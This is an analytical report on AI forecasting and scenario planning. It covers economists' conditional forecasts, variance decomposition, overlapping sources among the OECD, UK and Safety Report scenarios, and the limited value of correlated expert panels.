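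FutureSearch found the story's resemblance to real events unnerving. In the story, a model trained to write code also becomes good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic said that the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview had emerged in much the same way, and it limited access to about 40 organisations. Some of FutureSearch's other matches are looser, such as its comparison of the US government's attempt to bar Anthropic from federal contracts with a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who care about safety. A long story contains so many details that some will resemble the news, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it cannot count how many were right.

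The numerical markers for the end of 2026 are a better test. AI 2027 has the leading company earning $55 billion a year by then. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year by July, so the larger of the two was earning at least $50 billion. Time horizons look further behind. At the scenario's pace, AI should complete tasks that take people about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The best measurement in May was 3.1 hours, and reaching 120 by December would take more than five doublings, or about one every six weeks.

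## Asking economists about scenarios fixed in advance

The UK government, the OECD and the *AI 2027* team all gathered opinions and evidence before they finished their scenarios. Researchers can also write outline scenarios first and then ask experts what would follow in each. The answers are conditional forecasts, so an economist who thinks AI is overrated can still estimate what would happen to jobs if it were not.

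Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a scenario and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. They also estimated how likely each scenario was. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

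Only 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, calls the 69 economists surveyed "leading economists". But only two came from the team's list of famous economists, and 63 percent had never published in the field's top five journals. They were still well chosen for the subject, since nearly all of those not on the list worked on AI, economic growth or technological change.

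Young and European economists were overrepresented, so the team gave the other economists' answers more weight. This changed most results only slightly, but one of the headline forecasts, labour force participation in 2050 after rapid AI progress, fell from 58 to 55 percent. At today's population, that three-point difference is about 8 million people.

### Three scenarios for 2030

| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
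|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | AI can do half the jobs that take a person a day | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Publishable novels | Prize-winning novels, with AI negotiating the contracts |
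| Household robots | Load dishwashers slowly in some homes | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The other groups gave similar probabilities. The AI specialists put rapid progress at 16 percent, the superforecasters at 13 percent and the public at 18 percent.

### What the economists expected

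The table gives the median economist's forecasts. Growth is the yearly average over the five years up to the date shown, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent level | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
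| Participation, 2050 | | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 71.2% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

A coherent overall forecast is an average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. For growth in 2030 this gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47 percent

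which matches the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent. Medians need not combine so neatly, but an average can never lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Karger and colleagues therefore contacted experts whose overall forecast lay outside their own three conditional ones, and dropped the forecasts that they did not correct.

The economists thought even rapid progress would leave the economy within the range of US history. Growth averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939. In their written reasons, they often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips.

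The AI specialists agreed with the economists about how likely rapid progress was but expected it to have larger effects by 2050. Their median forecast for growth after rapid progress was 5.3 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the economists, 4.0 percent for the superforecasters and 4.5 percent for the public. Yet their forecast for the typical household's income was slightly lower than the economists' forecast, because they thought a larger share of income would go to the owners of capital.

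Respondents also estimated the effects of six policies, overall and after rapid progress. The median economist thought retraining grants would raise participation in 2030 by half a point overall and by one point after rapid progress, while a basic income of $1,000 a month would lower it by two points in either case. Estimates like these would help the labour ministry more than a finished story that leaves policy out, because they show whether economists expect a measure to work better or worse if AI advances quickly.

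### Where the disagreement lies

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that published estimates of the extra annual growth from AI range from 0.1 to 30 percent. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared such forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If so, economists who agreed on what AI could do would largely agree on its effect on growth.

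Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts. They explain the method with two invented forecasters.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Growth with rapid progress | 8% | 6% | 7.6% |
| Growth otherwise | 2% | 2.4% | 2.24% |

Each combined growth figure gives more weight to the forecaster who considers that scenario more likely. A considers rapid progress four times as likely as B does, so A's 8 percent counts four times as much as B's 6 percent. The two combined figures differ by 5.36 percentage points. Each forecaster is also unsure of their own growth figures, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points for rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise. The total variance has four parts.

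- Each forecaster's doubt about growth in a given scenario contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
- Disagreement about growth in a given scenario contributes 0.19. The two forecasters' figures have a variance of 0.64 with rapid progress and 0.04 otherwise, and 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.
- Each forecaster's doubt about which scenario will happen contributes 4.74. For a forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability p, this doubt is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.165, and 0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74.
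- Disagreement about which scenario will happen contributes 0.65. The variance of the two probabilities is 0.15² = 0.0225, and 0.0225 × 5.36² = 0.65.

The total is 6.05, and the last two parts make up 89 percent of it. In this example, the choice of scenario matters far more than anything else. The economists' actual forecasts gave almost the opposite result.

| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
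|---|---|---|
| Own doubt about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

About 5 percent of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 came from differences between scenarios. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a Marginal Revolution blog post, attributes a similar share to disagreement about AI's capabilities. But nearly all of that 5 percent reflects individual economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement of any kind made up 16.4 percent of the variance, and only about a fiftieth of that disagreement was about which scenario would happen.

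The economists still disagreed about AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Their disagreement hardly affected the growth forecasts because they thought rapid progress would add only about one point to growth. If they had expected the gap of 5.36 points in the invented example, the last part of the variance would have been about 30 times as large, and disagreement about AI would have made up roughly a third of all disagreement. Cunningham's claim may therefore still hold for the wider debate, which includes people who expect AI to multiply growth several times. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme views.

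The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The survey asked for ranges only overall and for rapid progress, so the team had to combine slow and moderate progress into one scenario and infer its range from those two. Some respondents' answers implied a negative variance, which is impossible, so the team left them out. Combining the scenarios puts economists who expect slow progress together with those who expect moderate progress. This matters little for growth in 2030, since the median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Separating them would probably change the 16.1 percent by about a point.

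The problem is more serious for 2050 because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One economist forecast high growth in all three scenarios because AI could still take off between 2030 and 2050. Another thought that the state of AI in 2030 would reveal very little about its state in 2050. If their forecasts for 2050 differed, part of the difference came from disagreement about AI, but the method would attribute all of it to economics. Some of the 39.7 percent for participation must come from such disagreement about AI.

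Other disagreements within a scenario have nothing to do with AI. Two economists with identical views on AI might expect different levels of immigration and therefore different growth. About two thirds of the disagreement about growth within scenarios came from the slow and moderate progress scenarios, where such differences probably matter most. The survey shows that economists who agreed on a scenario for 2030 would still disagree considerably, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that they mainly disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

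### How the wording shaped the answers

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how much businesses would use it. The median economist thought that if AI progressed rapidly, generative AI would assist with 24 percent of US work hours in 2030. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, modelled an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a model in which world output grows by 12 percent a year once AI automates 40 percent of tasks.

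Those figures and the economists' 3.3 percent rest on different assumptions about how widely AI is used. The two models assume that AI is already doing the work, while many of the economists expected companies to take years to adopt it. To compare them, a scenario writer would need to ask economists how much growth they expect at a stated level of AI use.

Each scenario also combines progress in research, programming, writing and robotics. Respondents who expected excellent software and clumsy robots had to pick the best match overall. According to Karger and colleagues, those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. These departures were reassuringly consistent, but they mean that the forecasts for "rapid" progress partly apply to a world without the robots that the scenario describes. The labour ministry would need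 separate answers for a future like the OECD's "Digital-Only AI".

The survey asked economists how likely each scenario was to be the one that most members of an expert panel would choose at the end of 2030. This wording avoids the error in LEAP's first survey. But respondents also saw that survey's average forecast of how the panel would vote, which was 29.8 percent for slow progress, 47.9 percent for moderate and 22.3 percent for rapid. Anyone who expected that split should have been nearly certain that moderate would win, but the economists gave it a 47.4 percent chance on average. The match with 47.9 may be a coincidence, but respondents could easily have taken the older numbers as probabilities and stayed close to them, so their answers are not fully independent of the earlier panel's. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the survey's prominent display of past economic data may have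 kept the economic forecasts too close to historical trends.

### The slow scenario at the end of 2026

Parts of the slow scenario already look out of date. It describes a world in 2030 in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems and human-run laboratories still make almost all the breakthroughs. AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026, including the Navier–Stokes solution, do not fit that description. The scenario also says that AI can do half the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out while the survey was still open, has a 12-hour time horizon, which suggests that AI could already do this on tidy tasks.

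The definitions leave room for argument. A capability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one working for the same time. The thousands of agents that worked on Navier–Stokes almost certainly cost more than a mathematician would earn in that time. Even so, a panel in 2030 that chose "slow" as the best match would probably do so because of robots, cost or reliability, not because AI could not produce new mathematics. The ministry should therefore raise the level of AI reasoning and programming in its own slow scenario and leave its assumptions about robots unchanged.

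The probabilities were already changing before these results. In February 2026 the Institute gave its standing panel a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent probability, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and slow progress 25 percent, compared with 40 percent. The panel had different members, so the later date may not explain the whole difference. But its economists' median forecast for growth in 2030 after rapid progress was 3.0 percent, close to the main survey's 3.3 percent. Conditional forecasts may well stay useful for longer than the probabilities, because news about AI changes how likely a scenario is more than it changes what would follow from it. A team can then keep the old conditional forecasts and update only the probabilities.

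Fixed dates cause part of the difficulty, because an expert who expects the rapid scenario in 2032 has to vote against it for 2030. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when the rapid scenario would happen.

### Threshold 2030

The Threshold 2030 conference brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters to Boston for two days in October 2024. Convergence Analysis, a research group, hosted it with Metaculus. The organisers wanted explanations as well as numbers, so they gave participants three scenarios for 2030, fixed in advance. They ranged from better versions of existing chatbots to AI that outperforms people at all cognitive work. In the middle scenario, AI outperforms people at 95 percent of well-defined tasks but still needs supervision.

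On the first day, participants wrote separately about all three scenarios, setting aside their own expectations about AI. They produced more than 100 pages on prices, wages, law, politics and the loss of purpose that might follow unemployment. For the most advanced AI, they projected unemployment as high as 40 percent, with governments paying a universal basic income. On the second day, five groups drew cause-and-effect diagrams showing how measurable facts, such as the length of clinical trials, affect productivity through regulation. They also debated whether workers' share of national income would rise or fall by 2030, and opinions moved towards expecting little change.

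As in the workshop that Lifland helped to run, having people write alone first protects the independence of their views. What they write also gives a scenario writer much more to use than a median does. A participation rate of 55 percent doesn't show who has stopped working or what they live on, but someone writing a page about the same world has to describe both.

The conference's numbers are harder to use because participants answered the forecasting questions according to their own expectations, without assuming any of the three scenarios. They predicted 9 percent fewer programmers by 2030, 6 percent more doctors and a 2 percent rise in global unemployment. These forecasts don't necessarily contradict the stories of mass unemployment, since a 5 percent chance of 40 percent unemployment adds less than two points to an average forecast. To tell whether the stories and forecasts are consistent,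 a reader would need to know how likely the participants thought the third scenario was.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Planners dividing a budget need to know roughly how likely each future is. Suppose the ministry can spend £100 million on a benefits system that would save £1 billion if AI progress were rapid and nothing otherwise. The system is worth buying if the chance of rapid progress is above 10 percent. The economists' average estimate was 14 percent, which makes the expected saving £140 million. GO-Science and the OECD gave no probabilities, so a ministry using their scenarios would have to guess the chance of rapid progress.

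The same example shows the danger of false precision. The median economist gave rapid progress 10 percent, at which the ministry would just break even. A quarter of the economists gave 6.7 percent or less, at which it would lose money. From a single figure of 14 percent, the ministry couldn't see that its decision depends on which economist it believes. It would do better to test the plan across the whole range from about 5 to 25 percent. If a plan pays off throughout the range, the exact probability doesn't matter. If it pays off only in part of the range, as this one does, the ministry can look for a cheaper first step, such as designing the system now and building it later.

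Probabilities can also lead people to ignore unlikely futures. A minister told that rapid progress has a 14 percent chance may plan only for the other 86 percent. Karger and colleagues warn against this, because the economists were least sure of the outcome in that scenario. The economists' pooled forecasts gave about a one in seven chance that, after rapid progress, labor force participation in 2050 would be below 45 percent. That would mean at least 45 million fewer people in the US workforce at today's population. The chance of reaching that outcome through rapid progress is about 2 percent (0.14 × 0.147), which planners could easily treat as zero.

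Later surveys of the standing panel applied the method to more extreme outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one in ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes questions about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and many of its forecasts assume specific AI scenarios. Multiplying probabilities is useful for such questions, but the result is only as reliable as the least reliable probability, and nobody has a record of accurately forecasting disasters of this size.

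Whether it makes sense to give scenarios probabilities also depends on how they are written. The slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios cover every possible future because respondents choose the best match, so their probabilities can add up to 100 percent. A set of five detailed stories leaves out most of what could happen, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 percent. A team can give probabilities to broad levels of AI capability and use the stories to illustrate them.

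The ministry should still prepare for any plausible outcome it could not cope with, and use the weights only to divide the rest of its budget.

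## Shared people and sources behind different scenarios

The UK's 2026 scenarios largely agree with the OECD's four futures and with the *International AI Safety Report*, which reproduces the OECD's scenarios. In all three documents, AI progress may slow, continue or speed up by 2030, and where it continues, AI completes work that takes a person about a month. This agreement counts for less if the three teams relied on the same people and data.

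The reports drew largely on the same people and sources, as their acknowledgements and references show. This is acceptable because few people understand advanced AI well, and a government that avoided everyone who had advised someone else would get worse advice. The overlap matters only in deciding how much weight to give the reports' agreement.

### People who appear more than once

| | OECD paper | Safety Report | UK scenarios, 2026 |
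|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Interviewed | Chair | |
| Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl | Gave input | Lead writers | |
| Hamish Hobbs | Lead author | | Outside expert |
| Sam Manning | | Writer | Outside expert |
| UK AI Security Institute | One interviewee, and input from two staff | Nine staff in the secretariat | Project team and workshops |

The closest link is between the first two. Hobbs and colleagues thank five members of the Safety Report team for discussions and input. Bengio and colleagues then worked with the OECD to include the finished scenarios in the Safety Report. This was not an outside endorsement, because people who had helped with the scenarios were among those who adopted them. The OECD also had a representative on the panel that reviewed the Safety Report's drafts, and seven of the nine people it interviewed worked on that report.

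The UK's AI Security Institute had a part in all three documents. GO-Science produced its scenarios with the institute and cites a paper co-written by Jonas Sandbrink, the institute staff member whom the OECD interviewed. Besides Hobbs, four of the 16 outside experts who helped GO-Science had also written or reviewed parts of the Safety Report. The published acknowledgements show no such link for the other eleven, so the UK team did hear from people outside this circle.

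*AI 2027* has closer ties to the official reports than its style suggests. An early draft used a simplified version of Tom Davidson's model of AI-driven research, and Davidson was one of the Safety Report's writers. Eli Lifland reviewed that report informally. Daniel Kokotajlo gave feedback on the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which discusses his scenario at length.

A list of names cannot show how far two people's errors overlap. A reviewer may have objected to a draft and been overruled. The Safety Report's contributors also include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and disagree with Davidson about many things. Bengio and colleagues call their writing team independent, meaning it had full discretion over the content, but a team with that discretion can still depend on the same evidence as everyone else.

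### One measurement in several reports

Shared data probably matter more than shared people. *AI 2027*, the OECD and the Safety Report all extrapolate METR's time-horizon trend, and GO-Science uses METR's time horizons as one of many sources on AI's abilities. The Safety Report includes the trend twice, once directly and once through the OECD's scenarios. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI might handle week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027, citing both METR and the *AI 2027* timelines supplement. The supplement itself extends METR's data, so the two citations rest largely on the same evidence.

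Some of the UK text closely follows the OECD paper, which GO-Science lists in its references. In both organisations' fastest scenario, robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". In both middle cases, people give AI high-level direction and it works within those bounds "towards a given objective". The month-long tasks in the UK's middle scenarios therefore don't independently confirm the OECD's figure, which came largely from METR's seven-month doubling time. A ministry that finds "a month" in three reports may have found a single measurement that two of them repeat.

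Forecasts of computing power also share sources. Hobbs and colleagues, in the OECD report, and Bengio and colleagues, in the Safety Report, both expect that current growth would allow a model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues credit a study led by Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI. Sevilla also reviewed the Safety Report informally, and one of his Epoch colleagues helped write it. The two reports also give similar rates of improvement in algorithms, about threefold a year, apparently from a single 2024 study.

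Using the best available data is better than inventing a worse series for variety, but any error in that data could affect all these scenarios.

### What correlated experts are worth

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. Suppose n experts each estimate a date, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two experts' errors is r. The variance of the panel's average is

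σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the errors were unrelated, m experts would give an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If r = 0, every expert counts in full, and if r = 1, the whole panel counts as one expert. The table uses the sizes of four groups from earlier sections: the OECD's interviewees, the UK's 2023 contributors, the LEAP panel at its launch, and the researchers who answered the HLMI question in 2023.

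| Experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 70 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 339 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,714 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many experts join a panel, their average can't be more accurate than that of 1/r independent experts, where r is the correlation between the panelists' errors. If a typical expert is wrong by 10 years and r is 0.3, the average of nine experts is typically wrong by 6.1 years, and adding 61 more experts only reduces that to 5.6.

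The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring r requires many resolved questions, and there are none about AGI. Researchers can't infer r from the experts' disagreement either, because an error that all the experts share doesn't change the gaps between their answers.

Near-term questions suggest that r is well above zero. In Todd's review, nearly everyone had expected too little, whereas independent errors should fall on both sides. If nine forecasters each independently had an even chance of guessing too high or too low, they would all err on the same side only once in 256 times.

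### A different test for range

The formula applies to averages, and most scenario teams do not average their experts' answers. GO-Science asked its 70 or so experts which factors mattered and which outcomes fitted together, so the figure of 3.2 does not measure the quality of its workshops. But it is a reason not to treat "more than 70 experts" as strong support for any single judgement they shared, such as the view that highly capable AI would occur alongside control by a few companies.

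One person with an unusual and well-argued view can be enough to widen the range of views, however closely the others agree. Suppose 5 percent of the experts a team might recruit think AI will hardly change office work. If the team picks people at random, the chance of missing this view is 0.95ⁿ, which is 63 percent with nine experts and 3 percent with 70. The 61 additional experts, who added almost nothing to the average, therefore make the team much less likely to miss the view. But inviting more people doesn't help if they all come from a network in which nobody holds it.

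So a team should test the range of its scenarios by listing the serious positions held outside its own circle and looking for each one in the finished set, rather than by counting the people it consulted. Sarma and colleagues describe three disputes that make a convenient starting list: whether present methods are enough for AGI, whether capable AI would change the economy quickly, and whether progress beyond human level would be gradual, sudden or held back by bottlenecks such as hardware. Their own review has a gap by this test, because they largely assume that investment and progress will continue and do not develop the case of a long "AI winter", though they consider one plausible.

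Teams that share evidence can still cover very different ranges of outcomes. *AI 2027* describes one path to superintelligence, while the OECD, with the same trend data available, describes four futures, the first of which is a complete stall in AI progress.

### RAND's argument from agreement

Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the shift towards earlier AGI dates because it appears in three methods that they call independent. However, the same AI releases influence both surveys and forecasting markets, and recent progress also affects models based on computing power. The best known of these is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compares AI with the human brain. It gave earlier dates once analysts put in the faster progress of the following years. If the errors of the three methods have a correlation of 0.8, together they provide about as much information as 1.15 independent methods.

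The review also cites an "independent European policy assessment", which concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published that assessment too. Two of its authors, Maksym Andriushchenko and Lucia Velasco, worked on the Safety Report, and Andriushchenko also advised the OECD. Sarma and colleagues add that the assessment reviewed "the same evidence", so its agreement mainly shows that a second group drew a similar conclusion from that evidence.

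Sarma and colleagues are more careful in later chapters, where they rate the shift in dates as a highly robust signal and explain that their ratings take independence into account. Yet their research proposals call for competing models with different assumptions, to find out whether the apparent convergence is a genuine signal or the product of shared blind spots. This is the right question to ask, but it was still open when they gave the rating. They also point out that outsiders have not systematically replicated the influential computing models. They treat the narrowing gap between optimistic and pessimistic dates as another reason to take the shift seriously, but the gap would also narrow if forecasters read one another's work.

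Their chapter on the limits of forecasting also raises a concern about who pays for the evidence. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. On LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model that differed substantially from the version it released. Hobbs and colleagues used both FrontierMath and LM Arena as evidence of AI progress. A scenario writer who treats a company's forecast and a test that the company funded as separate sources counts some of the same influence twice, though neither episode proves that the scores are wrong.

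Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own method fits poorly with that standard, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first drafts. The team checked the text and found no sign of a consistent bias in the models' mistakes, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots.

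None of this makes the shift towards earlier dates a mistake. By late 2026, AI results, especially in mathematics, were much better evidence of fast progress than agreement among forecasters had ever been.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts also affect the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The law stayed accurate for so long partly because the semiconductor industry's association built its technology roadmaps around it, and companies worked to keep pace because they expected their rivals to do so.

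Predictions about AGI may work in a similar way, by attracting money and talent. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody had predicted it, but a famous forecast of 2032 attracts enough investment to bring AGI forward to 2038. The forecast is then wrong by six years instead of eight, even though the reasoning behind it is no better. An alarming forecast can have the opposite effect if it leads to regulation that slows AI down.

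Company forecasts are the clearest case. The firms that spend the most on AI are often those that predict the earliest dates for transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that the predictions and the spending reinforce each other and cannot serve as independent confirmation. Large technology firms were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025, and some analysts read this as a sign that well-informed people expect transformative AI. But a firm might also invest heavily while doubting the early dates, because it would be ruined if it held back and a competitor's prediction proved right.

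Scenario teams risk circular reasoning. One team may base a scenario on company forecasts, officials may cite that scenario when they plan for fast progress, and the next team may then read the officials' plans as evidence that informed people expect it. If departments across government adopt GO-Science's scenarios as their baseline, their plans will be easier to compare, but when GO-Science next consults them, it will hear some of its own assumptions repeated.

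### Which differences between experts matter

People from different backgrounds can still make the same errors. LEAP's four professional groups, for example, gave much the same forecasts. The Safety Report's review panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Their range of backgrounds is valuable for learning how AI affects different places, but it adds little independence to a forecast if they all read the same studies.

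The kind of forecaster can matter more. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, and the superforecasters missed by the widest margin. In the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. A different panel would have reduced the error, but a mixture of the two groups would still have guessed too low.

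Experts can also share a motive. Desirability bias is the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it. If panel members all want the same outcome, their biases add to the panel's shared error instead of partly cancelling out. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that traders with a stake in AI companies may try to move the price in a thinly traded market. A panel of people who campaign against AI's dangers could have the opposite bias if they want their warnings confirmed.

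Organisers can look for this bias by asking each member how likely an outcome is and, separately, how welcome it would be. If the members who would most welcome an outcome also think it most likely, the organisers should ask for their reasons. The pattern alone is only weak evidence of bias, because a member may have joined a field after concluding, on good grounds, that it would succeed.

### Ways to reduce dependence

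The easiest remedy is to collect written answers before anyone speaks, so that discussion doesn't make the experts' answers more correlated than they already are. If nine experts' answers start with a correlation of r = 0.3 and a lively meeting raises it to 0.6, the group goes from being worth 2.6 independent experts to 1.6. The OECD avoided most of this risk by interviewing its nine experts. But private answers still reflect what people have already read. If everyone studied METR's chart the week before, they will give similar answers even in separate rooms.

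Recording where each claim comes from deals with that problem more directly. Sarma and colleagues propose a public comparison of the assumptions in the main forecasting models. A scenario team could keep a similar record for its own text, tracing each important number or judgement back to whoever first measured or estimated it. For the month-long tasks, the ministry's record would lead from the UK scenarios to the OECD paper and then to METR. The team can then remove one original source at a time and see which parts of its scenarios lose their support. If the speed of progress in every scenario depends on METR alone, the team knows to check METR's work first.

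Recruiting people who are known to disagree can help more than recruiting a large number of people. Ten experts with a correlation of r = 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. Two groups of five, with the same correlation inside each group but none between them, are worth 4.5, which is more than 70 experts from a single group would be worth. Real groups will never be completely separate, but the comparison shows that the gain comes from drawing on different groups. For the three disputes that Sarma and colleagues describe, as few as three well-chosen people could cover every position, since each person holds a view on all three disputes. A panel chosen this way is useful for showing the range of views, but its average means little because the organisers decided how many people from each side to invite.

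Outsiders may know less about AI, so their estimates may be less accurate. Suppose a team has 70 experts whose errors are correlated at r = 0.3, and it can add either a similar expert or an outsider whose errors have twice the variance but are unrelated to everyone else's. The similar expert adds the equivalent of about 0.001 of an independent expert. The outsider adds 0.5, but only if the team gives the outsider's estimate about 13 percent of the weight. If all 71 people were weighted equally, the outsider would change almost nothing. Few teams would give an outsider that much influence over a numerical estimate, so it may be more realistic to ask the outsider for a scenario instead.

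The last remedy is outside review, and its value depends on how independent the reviewers are. The OECD had its own Expert Group on AI Futures review the scenarios. Bengio and colleagues sent drafts to governments, civil society groups and companies, including RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sarma and colleagues took comments from Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they were assessing. Reviewers like these are good at catching factual mistakes but less likely to question assumptions they share with the authors. The most damaging criticism of the *AI 2027* timelines model came from people with no part in the project, whereas FutureSearch, which had adopted the project's method, mainly disagreed about the numbers.

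Sarma and colleagues therefore want reviewers to rebuild influential models from scratch and to write scenarios in which the forecasts turn out to be wrong. Intelligence agencies already use similar exercises. A scenario team could do this by paying two or three people who haven't worked on any of the related reports to describe the future the team is most likely to have missed.

Even a well-funded outsider will need the AI companies for some facts. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is in the companies' internal records, and most published accounts come from staff who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share these records with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Until they do, scenarios of rapid progress will depend partly on what the companies choose to disclose.
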